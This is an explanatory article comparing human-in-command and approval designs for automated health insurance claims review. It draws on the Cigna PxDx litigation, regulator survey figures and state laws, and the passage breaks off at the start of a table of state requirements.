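# Human-in-command design for automated claims systems

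## Claims systems and the places people can hold in them

A claims system is the combination of clerical work and software that an insurer or public body uses to decide whether to pay for something under a policy or programme. In health insurance, claims are usually for care, such as an operation, a drug or a week in a rehabilitation facility. US health insurers review millions of these claims each year and rely on some form of automation to do so. A wrong refusal can leave a patient without treatment, so it matters where in the process a person has a say, and over what.

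In human-in-command design, people set the coverage policy and the rules, decide the exceptions and make the clinical judgements. Software applies the rules and passes anything they do not settle to a person without deciding it. In approval design, the more common arrangement, software reaches a conclusion on a case and a person then confirms or rejects it. An insurer can truthfully say that either design has "human oversight", so an outsider learns very little from the phrase alone.

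### One request, from the surgeon's office to the appeal

A hypothetical patient has an arthritic knee, and her surgeon recommends a knee replacement followed by a stay in a rehabilitation facility. Her request for coverage passes through the stages that the health policy organisation KFF sets out in *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026).

The surgeon's office sends the insurer a request with billing codes and parts of the patient's medical record. If the plan requires prior authorization, the insurer decides whether to cover the operation before it takes place. Once the patient is in the rehabilitation facility, the insurer may check whether she still needs to be there (concurrent review). Afterwards the surgeon, the hospital and the facility submit claims, and the insurer decides whether to pay and how much, sometimes reviewing whether the care was necessary.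 Any of these steps can end in an adverse determination, meaning the insurer denies, reduces or downgrades what the doctor asked for. The patient can then appeal to the insurer and, if she has private coverage, to a reviewer independent of the plan.

Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, note that patients and doctors appeal only a small fraction of denials. They also cite an overturn rate of nearly 82% among appealed prior authorization denials in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that operate within the federal programme for older Americans. People presumably appeal the denials that look most wrong, so 82% is not a reliable estimate of the error rate for all denials. But appeals mostly help those who file them, and few people do, so the appeal stage is a poor place for the only careful human review of a case.

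At each stage the insurer has administrative questions to settle, about the plan and the paperwork, and clinical ones, about the patient.

| Stage | Administrative questions | Clinical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | Is she a member? Does the plan exclude this operation? Is the form complete? | Does this knee need replacing now? |
| Concurrent review | How many facility days does the plan allow? | Could she manage safely at home yet? |
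| Claim | Is this a duplicate? Do the codes match the authorization? | Was the care she received necessary? |
| Appeal | Did the appeal arrive in time? | Does the new evidence change the judgement? |

The clinical column covers decisions about medical necessity, the contractual and clinical test of whether this patient needs this service. The insurer's work of making these decisions is called utilization review. The distinction between clinical and administrative decisions also matters legally, because most of the state laws on AI in claims that KFF surveyed cover utilization review but not necessarily the administrative decisions.

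Some coverage questions require both a records check and a medical judgment. Many plans require "step therapy", which means the patient must try a preferred drug before the plan pays for another. Searching her pharmacy claims seems enough to establish whether she has tried it, but whether she should have to, given a past reaction to a similar drug, is a medical question. A system that only checks the claims makes a clinical decision without anyone noticing. An incomplete form can do the same damage, because a missing page can leave a patient who needs an operation with no evidence on file that she needs it.

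### Three kinds of software

The oldest kind of claims software runs on fixed rules. Someone writes down conditions ("approve a knee replacement if the imaging report describes severe arthritis and the record shows a course of physiotherapy") and the program applies them. The same facts always produce the same result, and a person who disagrees with it can find the rule that produced it. KFF notes that insurers have long used decision trees of this kind to generate approvals.

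Developers build predictive models differently, using a training procedure that adjusts the model until its outputs fit the outcomes of many past cases. For a new request, the model then produces a score, perhaps the probability that the insurer would have approved a similar one. Nobody wrote the rule that connects the facts to the score, and often nobody can state it. Mello and colleagues warn that predictive models offer little information about why a request was approved or denied, which makes a denial hard to contest. They also warn that training a model on an insurer's history treats old denials as correct answers, so any unjust pattern in them carries over. Training data can also lag behind the coverage policy. If the insurer dropped its physiotherapy requirement in March, a model trained on last year's cases may still penalise patients who skipped it.

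Language models, the newest kind, take in text and produce text. In claims work they extract facts from scanned records, summarise charts for reviewers, and draft letters. They can also hallucinate, which means producing a fluent statement that the record does not support. Any summary includes some facts and leaves out others, so it may bias the reviewer before she has formed her own view of the case.

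An insurer may well chain different kinds of system together. For example, a language model extracts "no physiotherapy on record" from the patient's chart, a fixed rule turns that into "criteria not met", and a predictive model sends the file to a fast queue or a slow one. The rule may be sensible and the result still wrong, because the physiotherapist's notes were in an attachment that the language model missed. To show that people are in command, an insurer therefore has to show both that people wrote the rules and where the facts came from.

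### How much of this insurers use

In the best-known count, 78 of 93 US health insurers (84%) said they used AI or machine learning for some purpose. The figures come from *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, published by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body through which US state insurance regulators set common standards. Sixteen states questioned the insurers under their legal power to examine companies, and NAIC staff analysed the answers. Fieldwork ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the press release (NAIC, 2025). Each insurer that answered either had more than $250 million in premiums nationwide in 2023 and did business in one of the sixteen states, or held a significant share of a market in one of them.

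The figures usually given for insurers' use of AI are 56% for utilization management, 44% for claims adjudication and 37% for prior authorization. Mello and colleagues describe these as the shares of insurers that "reported using" AI, but the percentages match the survey's deployment table only if one adds the companies that planned to start within a year to those that already had a system running. The regulators' memorandum, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), gives different figures, apparently because it leaves out every company with no AI in use or planned for the function.

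| Function | Companies with AI in production | Share of all 93 | Share with one-year plans added | Share in Humphreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization management | 42 | 45% | 56% | 70% |
| Claims adjudication | 31 | 33% | 44% | 62% |
| Prior authorization | 18 | 19% | 37% | 29% |

Even the figures in the low column are imprecise. It lists 18 companies as using AI in prior authorization, but elsewhere in the same survey 29 companies reported having AI in production to review prior authorizations for approval in the individual market alone. Several written answers also recur word for word, which suggests that sister companies under one owner filed the same reply, so the 93 companies may represent considerably fewer than 93 independent decisions to adopt. The survey's definition of AI included statistical models but excluded scorecards that map characteristics to decisions deterministically,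 so an insurer that denies claims by fixed rule could truthfully have answered "no".

Of the 76 companies that sold individual policies, 52 were using, planning or exploring AI to review prior authorizations for approval, and only 9 to review them for denial. One company described a model meant to either approve a request automatically or send it to a person for normal review, but never deny it.

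NAIC also asked companies what share of their algorithms acted without human intervention, what share suggested an answer to a person who then decided, and what share only supplied information. Of 84 responses, 54 put the fully automatic share at zero, and 57 reported at least some algorithms that suggested answers, which amounts to approval design. The question covered everything from marketing to fraud detection, so it cannot give a rate for claims alone. One respondent reasonably complained that the question was very poorly worded and asked whether to answer "by count of decisions or by impact of decisions".

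These numbers are getting old for a technology that changes this fast. KFF was still relying on the same survey in May 2026. The figures are best read as describing early 2025, and present use is probably higher.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), drafted by an expert group, define three approaches to human oversight: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. The group did not coin these terms. The definitions also appear in a footnote to *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a policy paper the Commission issued the same day.

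The footnote defines human-in-the-loop as human intervention in every decision cycle of the system, which it says "in many cases is neither possible nor desirable". Human-on-the-loop means people can intervene while designing the system and monitor its operation. Human-in-command, the widest of the three, means people can oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and "decide when and how to use the system in any particular situation". That may include deciding not to use it, setting how much discretion people have while it runs, or making sure someone can override it.

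The Commission's footnote defines in-the-loop as human intervention in every cycle, but *Human Agency and Oversight*, a web page that reproduces the guidelines' text, defines it as the *capability* for such intervention. A reviewer who could open every file but opens only one in fifty would meet the web page's definition but not the Commission's. The stricter reading is the useful one for claims work, because it requires a person to take part in each decision, or each decision of a given kind, before it takes effect.

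A person can take part in a decision and still have very little influence on it. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use an idea from computability theory and model the person as an "oracle", something outside the program that the program can consult. They look for "real queries", points at which different answers from the person leave different outcomes open. The power to halt the program does not count, so a person who can only let it finish or stop it is doing what they call trivial monitoring. If the program makes one real query and the person's answer becomes the output, they call it endpoint action. If the program makes real queries repeatedly, they call it involved interaction. In a claims system, a doctor who can only sign a finished denial letter or leave it unsigned is doing something close to trivial monitoring, even if her job title suggests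 otherwise.

"Human-in-command" is older than the guidelines and has never had one settled meaning. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body, adopted an opinion on AI in May 2017 (EESC, 2017). Its press release, *Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the rapporteur, Catelijne Muller, as saying that people should be in command of "if, when and how AI is used in our daily lives". That is a claim about choices society makes before any single case arises. But she also wanted people to keep control of machines "at all times", which could mean a person in every decision, and the term would then mean the same as human-in-the-loop. Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence* reports another version from her, in which a machine may take a decision so long as a human being can explain its reasons. The 2019 mention of overriding could be read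 as saying that being in command means having the final say. For Chiodo and colleagues, it means that humans determine the system's "high-level functioning".

From here on, "human-in-command" has the narrow sense given at the start: people set policy and rules, decide exceptions and make clinical judgements, while software executes the rules and escalates the rest. This is closest to the version in Chiodo and colleagues, but it also specifies who handles individual cases that the rules do not cover. Defining the term as a person having the final say would not help compare designs, because every approval system meets that definition. A reviewer can always formally say no, but may not do so because of automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's output where one's own examination would have led elsewhere). Requiring a person in every decision would be safer in some ways, but clerks would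 have to review every duplicate invoice and doctors would have less time for difficult cases.

An insurer could satisfy the narrow sense without asking whether it should automate a given kind of claim at all, which was Muller's first question. Someone also has to be responsible for answering that question.

### The four roles

The **policy owner** is the named person who answers for a rule's content and effects. Some insurers have a similar role. One told NAIC that a "program owner" is accountable for each AI project's compliance with company policy and for monitoring its impacts. The policy owner's job covers the rule as well as the software. If the physiotherapy requirement keeps out patients who plainly need surgery, the policy owner has a problem to fix even if the program is running exactly as its developers intended.

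An **exception decider** handles cases that the rules do not settle, or where someone with authority may override the outcome the rules prescribe. Many of these cases are not medical. Suppose the knee patient's appeal arrives nine days late because the insurer sent the denial to her old address. The deadline rule is clear but produces a bad result here, so someone needs the authority to accept the appeal anyway.

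The **clinical reviewer** decides whether this patient needs this service, based on the record rather than a score. One company in the survey reserves "ultimate decision-making authority" for its staff when a clinical decision would deny, reduce or modify a service. In a small plan, the same doctor might also serve as exception decider without great harm.

The **auditor** should not hold any of the other three roles. Auditors check whether people in those roles are doing what the design assumes, and they cannot do this well for rules they wrote or files they decided. They need to look at approvals and automatic payments as well as denials, and at the cases that never reached a person. In Humphreys, 59 companies reported auditing their AI models and 25 did not, though auditing a model is narrower than auditing the people around it. One insurer also monitors how long its decision-makers take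 over each case, on the theory that someone who agrees with the machine very quickly may not be making a decision.

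## How approving automated conclusions differs from setting the rules

In the autumn of 2021, a doctor ordered a vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland man with persistent bone pain. The test confirmed a deficiency, which can lead to osteoporosis if untreated. Cigna, the insurer that managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill because it considered the test medically unnecessary. ProPublica reported the case in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an investigation with The Capitol Forum. The claim is a useful test of the two designs because it was small and ordinary, and an independent doctor later found that Cigna should have paid it.

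### One blood test in both designs

Cigna used an approval design. By ProPublica's account, software flagged a mismatch between the test and the diagnosis, and a medical director (a doctor employed by the insurer to review claims) signed the denial. Van Terheyden appealed, and in April 2022 a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although a deficiency would have been hard to document without a test. He then appealed to an outside reviewer, who decided in late June that the test was justified. Cigna paid for the blood test more than half a year after it was done.

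In a human-in-command design, the policy owner might keep a list of diagnoses for which the plan automatically pays for a vitamin D test. Suppose the list omits persistent bone pain. The software pays every claim that matches the list but is not programmed to deny the rest. It sends van Terheyden's claim, undecided, to a clinical reviewer with his doctor's notes, and she decides whether he needed the test. She can also tell the policy owner about the gap in the list.

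| | Approval design | Human-in-command design |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer sees first | A proposed denial | The patient's record and an open question |
| What she has to answer | Do you confirm this denial? | Did this patient need this test? |
| What disagreement costs her | Finding the record, reading it and justifying a change | No more than agreement, since she reads the record either way |
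| What she can change | This claim | This claim, and through the policy owner, the list |
| Who answers for the result | The doctor who signed, though others wrote the list | The reviewer for her judgement, the policy owner for the list |

A reviewer in an approval design can agree with a click, but to disagree she has to investigate while other claims pile up. This difference in effort matters most when the queue is long. Even a conscientious reviewer may then investigate only the denials that look odd at a glance. Van Terheyden's denial would not have looked odd, because the reason it was wrong was in his medical history.

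His first appeal shows why it also matters what a reviewer can change. The second Cigna doctor's letter referred to his records, so someone had apparently consulted them, but Cigna still refused to pay. If the coverage criteria require a previously documented deficiency, a patient's first test can never meet them, and a reviewer who applies them faithfully will turn down everyone in van Terheyden's position. The outside reviewer could get him his $350, but only someone with authority over the criteria could help the next patient.

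A drawback of the human-in-command version is that a clinician has to read a medical record to settle a $350 bill. Cigna built its system largely to avoid that expense.

### How PxDx worked

Former executives told ProPublica that denying a claim on medical grounds could cost an insurer a few hundred dollars, because staff typically entered the claim, a nurse screened it and a medical director reviewed it. For a cheap test, it made more sense to pay. Dr Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna recruited in 2010 to help find savings, changed that with a system similar to one he said he had already built at UnitedHealthcare. When asked, UnitedHealthcare did not directly address whether it used such a system.

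Muney's team made a list of tests and procedures and the illnesses for which Cigna would accept each one. Cigna called the system PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Each claim has a procedure code and a diagnosis code, and the software checks whether the pair is on the list. Cigna says the system automatically approves claims with the right diagnosis codes. Claims that failed the check went to medical directors, who signed the denials electronically in batches. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said, adding that it took ten seconds to do fifty.

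Internal records that the reporters saw show more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, averaging 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of review altogether. The doctor who signed van Terheyden's letter denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year, which at the average pace would have taken her about 40 hours, or one working week. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how quickly they had cleared their PxDx cases.

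These figures are somewhat uncertain. The case counts come from a spreadsheet column headed "PxDx", and former Cigna doctors told the reporters that the numbers in it were denials. Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about them. The records also don't show how many claims PxDx approved, so nobody outside the company can work out what share it denied. Even if the true average were ten times higher, a doctor would have had 12 seconds to decide whether a patient needed a medical test.

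### People wrote the list

PxDx applied a fixed rule, with no predictive or language model, and people decided what went into it. In 2014, for example, Cigna officials considered adding a test of the autonomic nervous system, which helps doctors find nerve damage caused by diabetes or autoimmune disease. Until then, Cigna had paid for every such test without looking at the patient's file. In an internal presentation, officials estimated that adding the test would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. They acknowledged that the change would "create a negative customer experience" and might raise patients' out-of-pocket costs, but Cigna added the test.

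The expected saving was about $135 per denied claim. If a conventional denial cost even $150 to process, denying these claims individually would have lost money. The change could save money only if nobody spent much time on each patient. ProPublica's account of the presentation includes no estimate of how many of the 17,800 patients would have needed the test.

Cigna therefore had people setting policy, which is one part of human-in-command design. It lacked the other parts, because no one looked for exceptions and, if the former employees are right, no one exercised clinical judgement on individual claims. A human-in-command system could use the same list unchanged, but it would have to handle claims that do not match differently. An unusual pairing of test and diagnosis may mean that the test was unnecessary, that a clerk chose the wrong code, or that the patient has a problem no one considered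 when writing the list. Cigna's software treated all of these as grounds for denial. According to ProPublica, Medicare and Medicaid also have a system that automatically blocks wrongly coded claims, but it does not reject payment on medical grounds.

Muney defended the system as a way to prevent care that Cigna considered unneeded or even harmful, and he argued that everyone gains when health costs fall. An insurer has good reasons to refuse some tests, and a published list at least treats patients with the same codes alike. But a list that is right about most patients can still be wrong about a particular one, and only the medical director was in a position to notice before the letter went out.

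### Cigna's defence

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In Clarkson Law Firm's *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the six plaintiffs allege that Cigna's policies promised that medical necessity would be determined "by a Medical Director", but that PxDx determined it instead. They seek to represent everyone whose claims Cigna denied in this way. The complaint takes the figures of 300,000 denials and 1.2 seconds from ProPublica, so it does not independently confirm them.

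In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using the process to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. The label matters little for the design, since a lookup table can settle a claim as finally as a neural network. It may matter more for what insurers disclose, because the state regulators' survey did not count deterministic scorecards as AI.

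Cigna gave a fuller account in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed that May. It said PxDx was meant to speed up approval of covered services and to send claims that did not meet its coverage policies to medical directors for "review and sign-off". Cigna said the directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, and could approve the denial if they agreed. It called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gave no other. It also said its letters gave patients specific reasons and told them how to appeal. Its doctors, it said, could and would reverse a denial if they received evidence that the service was necessary.

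Some of this seems inconsistent with how Cigna had handled the nerve test. It had been paying for all of those tests without review, so listing them could not have made approval much easier. Ron Howrigon, a former executive, made the same point more generally to ProPublica: "They were paying all these claims before. Then they weren't."

Even in the account Cigna gave the court, its doctors do not read patients' records. They see the codes and the policy, which the software has already compared. A doctor might catch a faulty match this way, but she could not find out why van Terheyden's doctor suspected a deficiency without seeing that doctor's notes. More time would not have helped her much unless Cigna had also given her more information.

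Cigna also stressed that it applied PxDx only after patients had received care, so the system denied payment rather than treatment. That lowers the stakes compared with prior authorization, but the sums were not always trivial. One plaintiff, Abdulhussein Abbas, alleges that PxDx denials included $36,565 in charges for monitoring during back surgery.

### What the court has decided

On 31 March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on Cigna's request to dismiss the suit, in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). At this stage a judge mostly assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach of the law. He does not decide the merits, as Courthouse News noted in *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025).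 However, the order contains one factual finding, about whose claims went through PxDx, because Cigna submitted evidence on that point and the plaintiffs submitted none in reply.

| Issue | Plaintiffs | Cigna | Judge Drozd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent per claim | 1.2 seconds on average | Inaccurate | Assumed the plaintiffs' figure |
| Who decided medical necessity | PxDx | Medical directors, using PxDx | Assumed the plaintiffs' account |
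| Whether pressing a button counts as a medical director's determination | No | Directors' use of PxDx satisfied the plan | No |
| Whether PxDx denied the claims of Kisting-Leung, Thornhill and Bredlow | Yes | No | Found that it did not |
| Whether the plans entitled the plaintiffs to payment | Yes | They cited no plan term that did | Agreed that they had not cited one |

Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, turned out not to have had her claims denied through PxDx. A Cigna medical officer testified in writing that patients always received a separate letter after a PxDx denial and that no such letters existed for her or two other plaintiffs. Judge Drozd dismissed these three plaintiffs' challenges to PxDx and all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits. He allowed the plaintiffs to amend the complaint, but they chose not to.

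For anyone designing a claims system, the most important part of the ruling concerns the plan's promise that a medical director would make the decision. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors were the ones using PxDx. Judge Drozd rejected the idea that software may make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He held that this reading conflicted with the plan's plain language, even assuming that Cigna deserved deference in interpreting it. He was ruling on what the plan's words mean, and it remains to be proved whether Cigna's doctors merely pushed a button.

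Judge Drozd reached a similar conclusion about a California statute that allows only a licensed physician or another competent, licensed health professional to deny a request for reasons of medical necessity. At 1.2 seconds per claim, he wrote, the doctor "allegedly cannot even provide oversight for the algorithm". Cigna argued that ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans, overrode the state claim. He disagreed because ERISA permits state laws that regulate insurance, and he considered this statute one of them.

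Two claims therefore survived. Samantha Dababneh, Randall Rentsch and Abbas could argue that Cigna had breached its duties as the administrator of their plans, and Dababneh and Abbas could also sue under California's unfair competition law. The plaintiffs want the court to order Cigna to change how it handles claims. Judge Drozd treated this request as separate from a demand for unpaid benefits, quoting an earlier case in which judges observed that paying one patient would leave the insurer's method in place. This legal distinction is much the same as the one in the table of the two designs, between correcting a case and correcting the procedure that produced it.

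Cigna later summarised the order in its own favour. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, it told the court that the plaintiffs had failed to point to anything in their plans that prohibits a system like PxDx. It cited the part of the order about whether the plans required Cigna to pay for particular services. But the judge had found that the plaintiffs adequately alleged that the way Cigna made its decisions violated the plan.

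The suit is currently scheduled for trial on 30 November 2027, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) of 24 August 2026. The filing, which names only Dababneh and Rentsch as plaintiffs, says that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that lawyers had begun questioning its witnesses under oath. The parties asked the judge to let them question Cigna's last corporate representative on 13–15 October and to set 29 October as the date for the plaintiffs' request to represent a wider class. Briefing on that request would run until March 2027. The parties are sharing witnesses with a similar suit in Connecticut, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*, so the same testimony may be used in both cases.

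### Why a longer look may not be enough

If the reported figures are right, Cigna's doctors using PxDx had no time to examine a claim and no record to examine. Automation bias is therefore the wrong term, because it describes someone who follows a machine's output when their own examination would have led to a different conclusion, which presupposes that they could have made an examination. Warning the doctors about automation bias, or training them to be more sceptical, would have achieved very little.

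If an insurer fixes both problems, giving each reviewer ten minutes and the full record, automation bias becomes a concern, as does anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one encounters. A doctor who opens a file headed "not medically necessary" may read it for reasons to overturn that conclusion, and a thin record will offer few. Without the heading, she might have called the patient's physician to ask why he ordered the test. With it, missing information counts against the patient instead of prompting the doctor to find out more.

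An insurer can keep the approval step and still reduce this risk. It can hide the software's conclusion until the reviewer has recorded her own, so that it has two opinions to compare. It can also show her facts that the software did not use, such as the physician's notes in a case decided on codes. Both measures reduce the time that automation saves. They also make her work more like a reviewer's work in a human-in-command system, where she begins with the patient and has no proposed answer to confirm.

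A weak approval step can leave patients worse off than openly automatic denials would. A patient who sees a doctor's signature on a denial letter may assume that a doctor has considered the case and see little point in arguing. Van Terheyden suspected otherwise because his letter was vaguely worded, but he was a physician, and most patients would have less knowledge to judge such a letter by. A regulator who asks whether doctors review denials could also be misled, because the insurer can truthfully produce a signature for every one.

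### The case for approval designs

PxDx is an approval design at its weakest. A well-run one has advantages that a human-in-command system gives up, most obviously that a person sees every case. In a human-in-command system, software settles most claims alone. If it misreads a date in a chart and applies the wrong benefit year, the claim may never reach anyone who would notice. A reviewer who had to approve each result would have a chance to catch the mistake.

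Spending five minutes on each of the 300,000 denials would have taken 25,000 hours, or the full-time work of nearly 80 doctors for two months. Muney told ProPublica that reviewing every rejection manually would be an "administrative hassle." He also said it would mean hiring many more medical directors, which is surely right.

A human-in-command design does not remove this cost. If the software escalated all 300,000 unmatched claims, the insurer would still need as many clinicians to review them. The design rules out the cheapest option, which is to deny claims as medically unnecessary when no clinician has considered the patient, and it forces the policy owner to choose openly among the alternatives. She can pay for the clinicians, or pay cheap claims without review, as Cigna did with the nerve test before 2014. She can also ask for an explicit exclusion in the plan, so that employers and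 patients know about it before a patient needs the test.

Approval designs also provide a clear signatory. Under the California statute, a licensed professional must make any denial based on medical necessity, and a signature on each letter gives the patient and the regulator a name. A human-in-command system divides responsibility between the reviewer and the policy owner, which may leave a patient unsure whom to challenge. But approval designs have this advantage only if insurers supply the name. Dababneh, who also lost coverage for a vitamin D test, alleges that her denial letter was signed by "Cigna Healthcare" rather than a doctor. Even when a doctor does sign, she may be taking responsibility for a decision she had little part in making.

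The best argument for approval designs is probably that reviewers can see harm early. A policy owner who looks at monthly totals may notice only that spending on vitamin D tests has fallen. A doctor who sees twenty patients with bone pain in the same week may realise that the list has a gap. Waiting for appeals takes much longer. Van Terheyden needed about seven months to reach an outside reviewer, and Cigna estimated in one internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. The plaintiffs put the share of policyholders who appeal at roughly 0.2%, but that figure comes from data on insurance marketplace plans in general.

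A doctor can notice such a pattern only if she can see what is wrong with the patients, and it will be fixed only if somebody who can change the list listens to her. Two former Cigna doctors thought PxDx was unfair to patients and said the claims it sent for denial lacked even basic information such as race and gender. An insurer could get most of the benefit of doctors' review without having anyone approve every result. Clinicians could regularly read a sample of the claims its software has settled and report what they find directly to the policy owner.

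## Dividing decisions between software and people, within the law

An insurer that lets software settle some claims alone has to decide which ones. Sorting by type of decision makes most sense, because a single request usually involves several types. The knee patient's request involves a membership check, a search for exclusions and a judgement about her knee. Software that can safely check her membership may be unfit to make the judgement about her knee.

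### Five questions for each type of decision

The policy owner can ask of each type:

1. Does a written rule settle it without judgement? One test is to give two trained clerks the same file and the same rule. If they could reasonably reach different answers, the rule leaves something to judgement. "Refuse if the physiotherapy was inadequate" fails this test.
2. Is the outcome adverse? Anything less than the doctor asked for counts. If the surgeon requests fourteen days in the rehabilitation facility and the software approves seven, it has denied seven.
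3. Is the question clinical? It is if the right answer depends on the patient's condition or treatment, whatever heading the insurer files it under.
4. Can someone undo an error in time? An insurer can refund a $350 blood test months later. It can't give rehabilitation back to a patient who went home too early and fell.
5. Who bears the error until then? A patient usually has less room than an insurer to absorb a mistake.

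If no rule settles the matter, the software always escalates it. If a rule settles it and the patient gets everything her doctor asked for, the software can usually decide. A clinical refusal goes to a clinician even when a rule seems to settle it, because whoever wrote the rule never saw the patient. Software can issue a non-clinical refusal that rests on a clear rule if somebody can correct a mistake before it does harm and the person affected is able to wait for the correction.

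| Decision | Does a rule settle it? | Adverse? | Clinical? | Can someone undo an error in time? | Who bears the error? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear approval | Yes | No | Often, but the file meets criteria that clinicians wrote | Rarely, once the patient has had the care | Insurer, then everyone who pays premiums | Software, except for dangerous or very costly care |
| Duplicate claim | Usually | Yes | No | Yes, if the provider can resubmit | Provider, or a patient who gets the bill | Software for exact matches, a person for near ones |
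| Excluded service | Only if the plan names the service | Yes | Sometimes | Often not, if the patient is waiting for care | Patient | Software for unambiguous exclusions after care, otherwise a person |
| Medical-necessity denial | No | Yes | Yes | Often not | Patient | Clinical reviewer |
| Downcoding (paying for a cheaper service than the one billed) | Sometimes | Yes | Often | Usually, since it concerns money | Provider, sometimes the patient | A person who has read the record, and a clinician if severity is in dispute |
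| Suspected fraud | No | Yes, once the insurer withholds payment | Sometimes | Partly, since an accusation can outlast a refund | The accused provider or patient | Software flags, an investigator decides |
| Request for an exception | No | Only if the insurer refuses it | Often | Depends on the care | Patient | Exception decider, or clinical reviewer if the grounds are medical |

The duplicate claim is probably the most mechanical refusal in the table, but software can still get it wrong. A patient who has both knees replaced on the same day can generate two bills with the same date and procedure code. A crude rule will refuse to pay for the second knee, so near matches go to a person.

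When software flags a claim for suspected fraud, the danger is that the insurer holds the payment "pending review" and nobody ever makes a decision. The Iowa General Assembly's *House File 2635* (2026) sets deadlines for part of this process. A reviewer who selects a claim for audit must tell the provider within 15 days and finish within 45 days of receiving the documents. The deadlines apply to audits that begin in 2027 or later and exclude claims that a state or federal authority is actively investigating for fraud.

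### Why software may approve more freely than it denies

State lawmakers have mostly distinguished approvals from denials as the table does. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) lets insurers use algorithms to "process and approve" requests, but not to deny care as medically unnecessary without human review. In a joint release, EIN Presswire's *Polis Signs Bill to Strengthen AI Guardrails in Healthcare* (2026), Representative Sheila Lieder, a sponsor of Colorado's law, said insurers can use AI to speed up approvals but not "exclusively to deny coverage".

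The main reason is that a wrong denial harms one patient, who may be ill and may not appeal, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money, a loss it can spread over all its members.

Spreading a cost across members doesn't eliminate it, though. Suppose software approves 100,000 scans a year at $400 each, and a careful reviewer would have refused 3% of them. The insurer has wrongly spent $1.2 million, or $2.40 for each of 500,000 members. At the same error rate, 10,000 operations at $30,000 each would add $18 per member. Employers and members pay for these errors through premiums, including members who can barely afford their cover. Cigna's estimate of $2.4 million a year for the nerve test is a real example, but it is an upper limit on the waste because some of those patients presumably needed the test.

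Some evidence also supports prior authorization, in which insurers review requests before treatment. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) cites a report by MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, which notes studies suggesting that the practice can cut costs without harming quality. The same report lists delayed care, declining health and extra paperwork among the harms.

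The error rate in automatic approvals will also probably change after launch. KFF describes hospitals and doctors using AI to write up visits, prepare requests and assign billing codes that pay more. If "six weeks of physiotherapy without improvement" triggers an automatic approval, more records will contain that phrase, and some of them will be wrong. Patients rarely complain about an approval, so the insurer has to look for these mistakes itself.

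An insurer can limit the damage from wrong approvals by capping the price of what software may approve alone and by having clinicians check a sample. It should also keep some approvals with clinicians because of the risk to the patient, since a refund doesn't undo an unnecessary spinal operation. An insurer generally shouldn't approve care quickly and revoke the approval later. Under the Utah Legislature's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (2026), it may not revoke an authorization once an eligible patient has received the care as authorized, unless the provider's information was fraudulent or materially wrong.

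### Administrative denials

Administrative denials are the hardest to assign to either software or people. A patient whose plan refuses surgery because of a missing form still goes without surgery, although these denials resemble the refusals that software handles best and a clerk could issue many of them without medical training. Many state laws on utilization review may not cover these denials. An insurer that has to pay a doctor to sign "not medically necessary" but can use software to issue "documentation incomplete" therefore has a financial reason to prefer the second wording, even if nobody intends to evade the law.

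Applying an exclusion can require clinical judgment. Many plans exclude cosmetic surgery, and eyelid surgery is often cosmetic, but not when the lid droops far enough to block the patient's sight. A rule that refuses every claim with the eyelid surgery code treats a clinical question as a contractual one. A sensible policy owner would let software apply an exclusion only if someone could confirm that it applies from the plan document and the bill, without opening the patient's record.

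Missing documents need different handling because the insurer doesn't yet have the information to decide. The software can ask for the document, keep the request open and escalate it if nothing arrives. California law already works roughly this way. If a plan can't decide on time because information is missing, it must tell the patient and the provider in writing what it still needs and when it expects to decide. Utah gives providers at least two business days to supply missing information in urgent cases and requires insurers to let providers correct unintentional errors that led to a denied claim. It also makes insurers report how many requests they denied for incomplete information, so a regulator could notice a sudden increase.

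Iowa may go further. From 2027, its clinician rule applies to any decision to "deny or downgrade a request for prior authorization", and that sentence doesn't mention medical necessity. Read literally, the rule would require a specialist to make the decision even when the plan excludes the service. However, the section takes its definition of prior authorization from existing law, which may narrow the rule.

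### What seven states require of the reviewer

The seven state laws below all require a person to take part in at least some adverse decisions when software is used. They differ on who that person must be and how much the person must do.

| State | In force | Decisions covered | What the law requires | Can an approval design comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1 January 2025 | Medical necessity, before, during or after care | A competent licensed clinician decides after considering the history and circumstances | Yes, if she really considers them |
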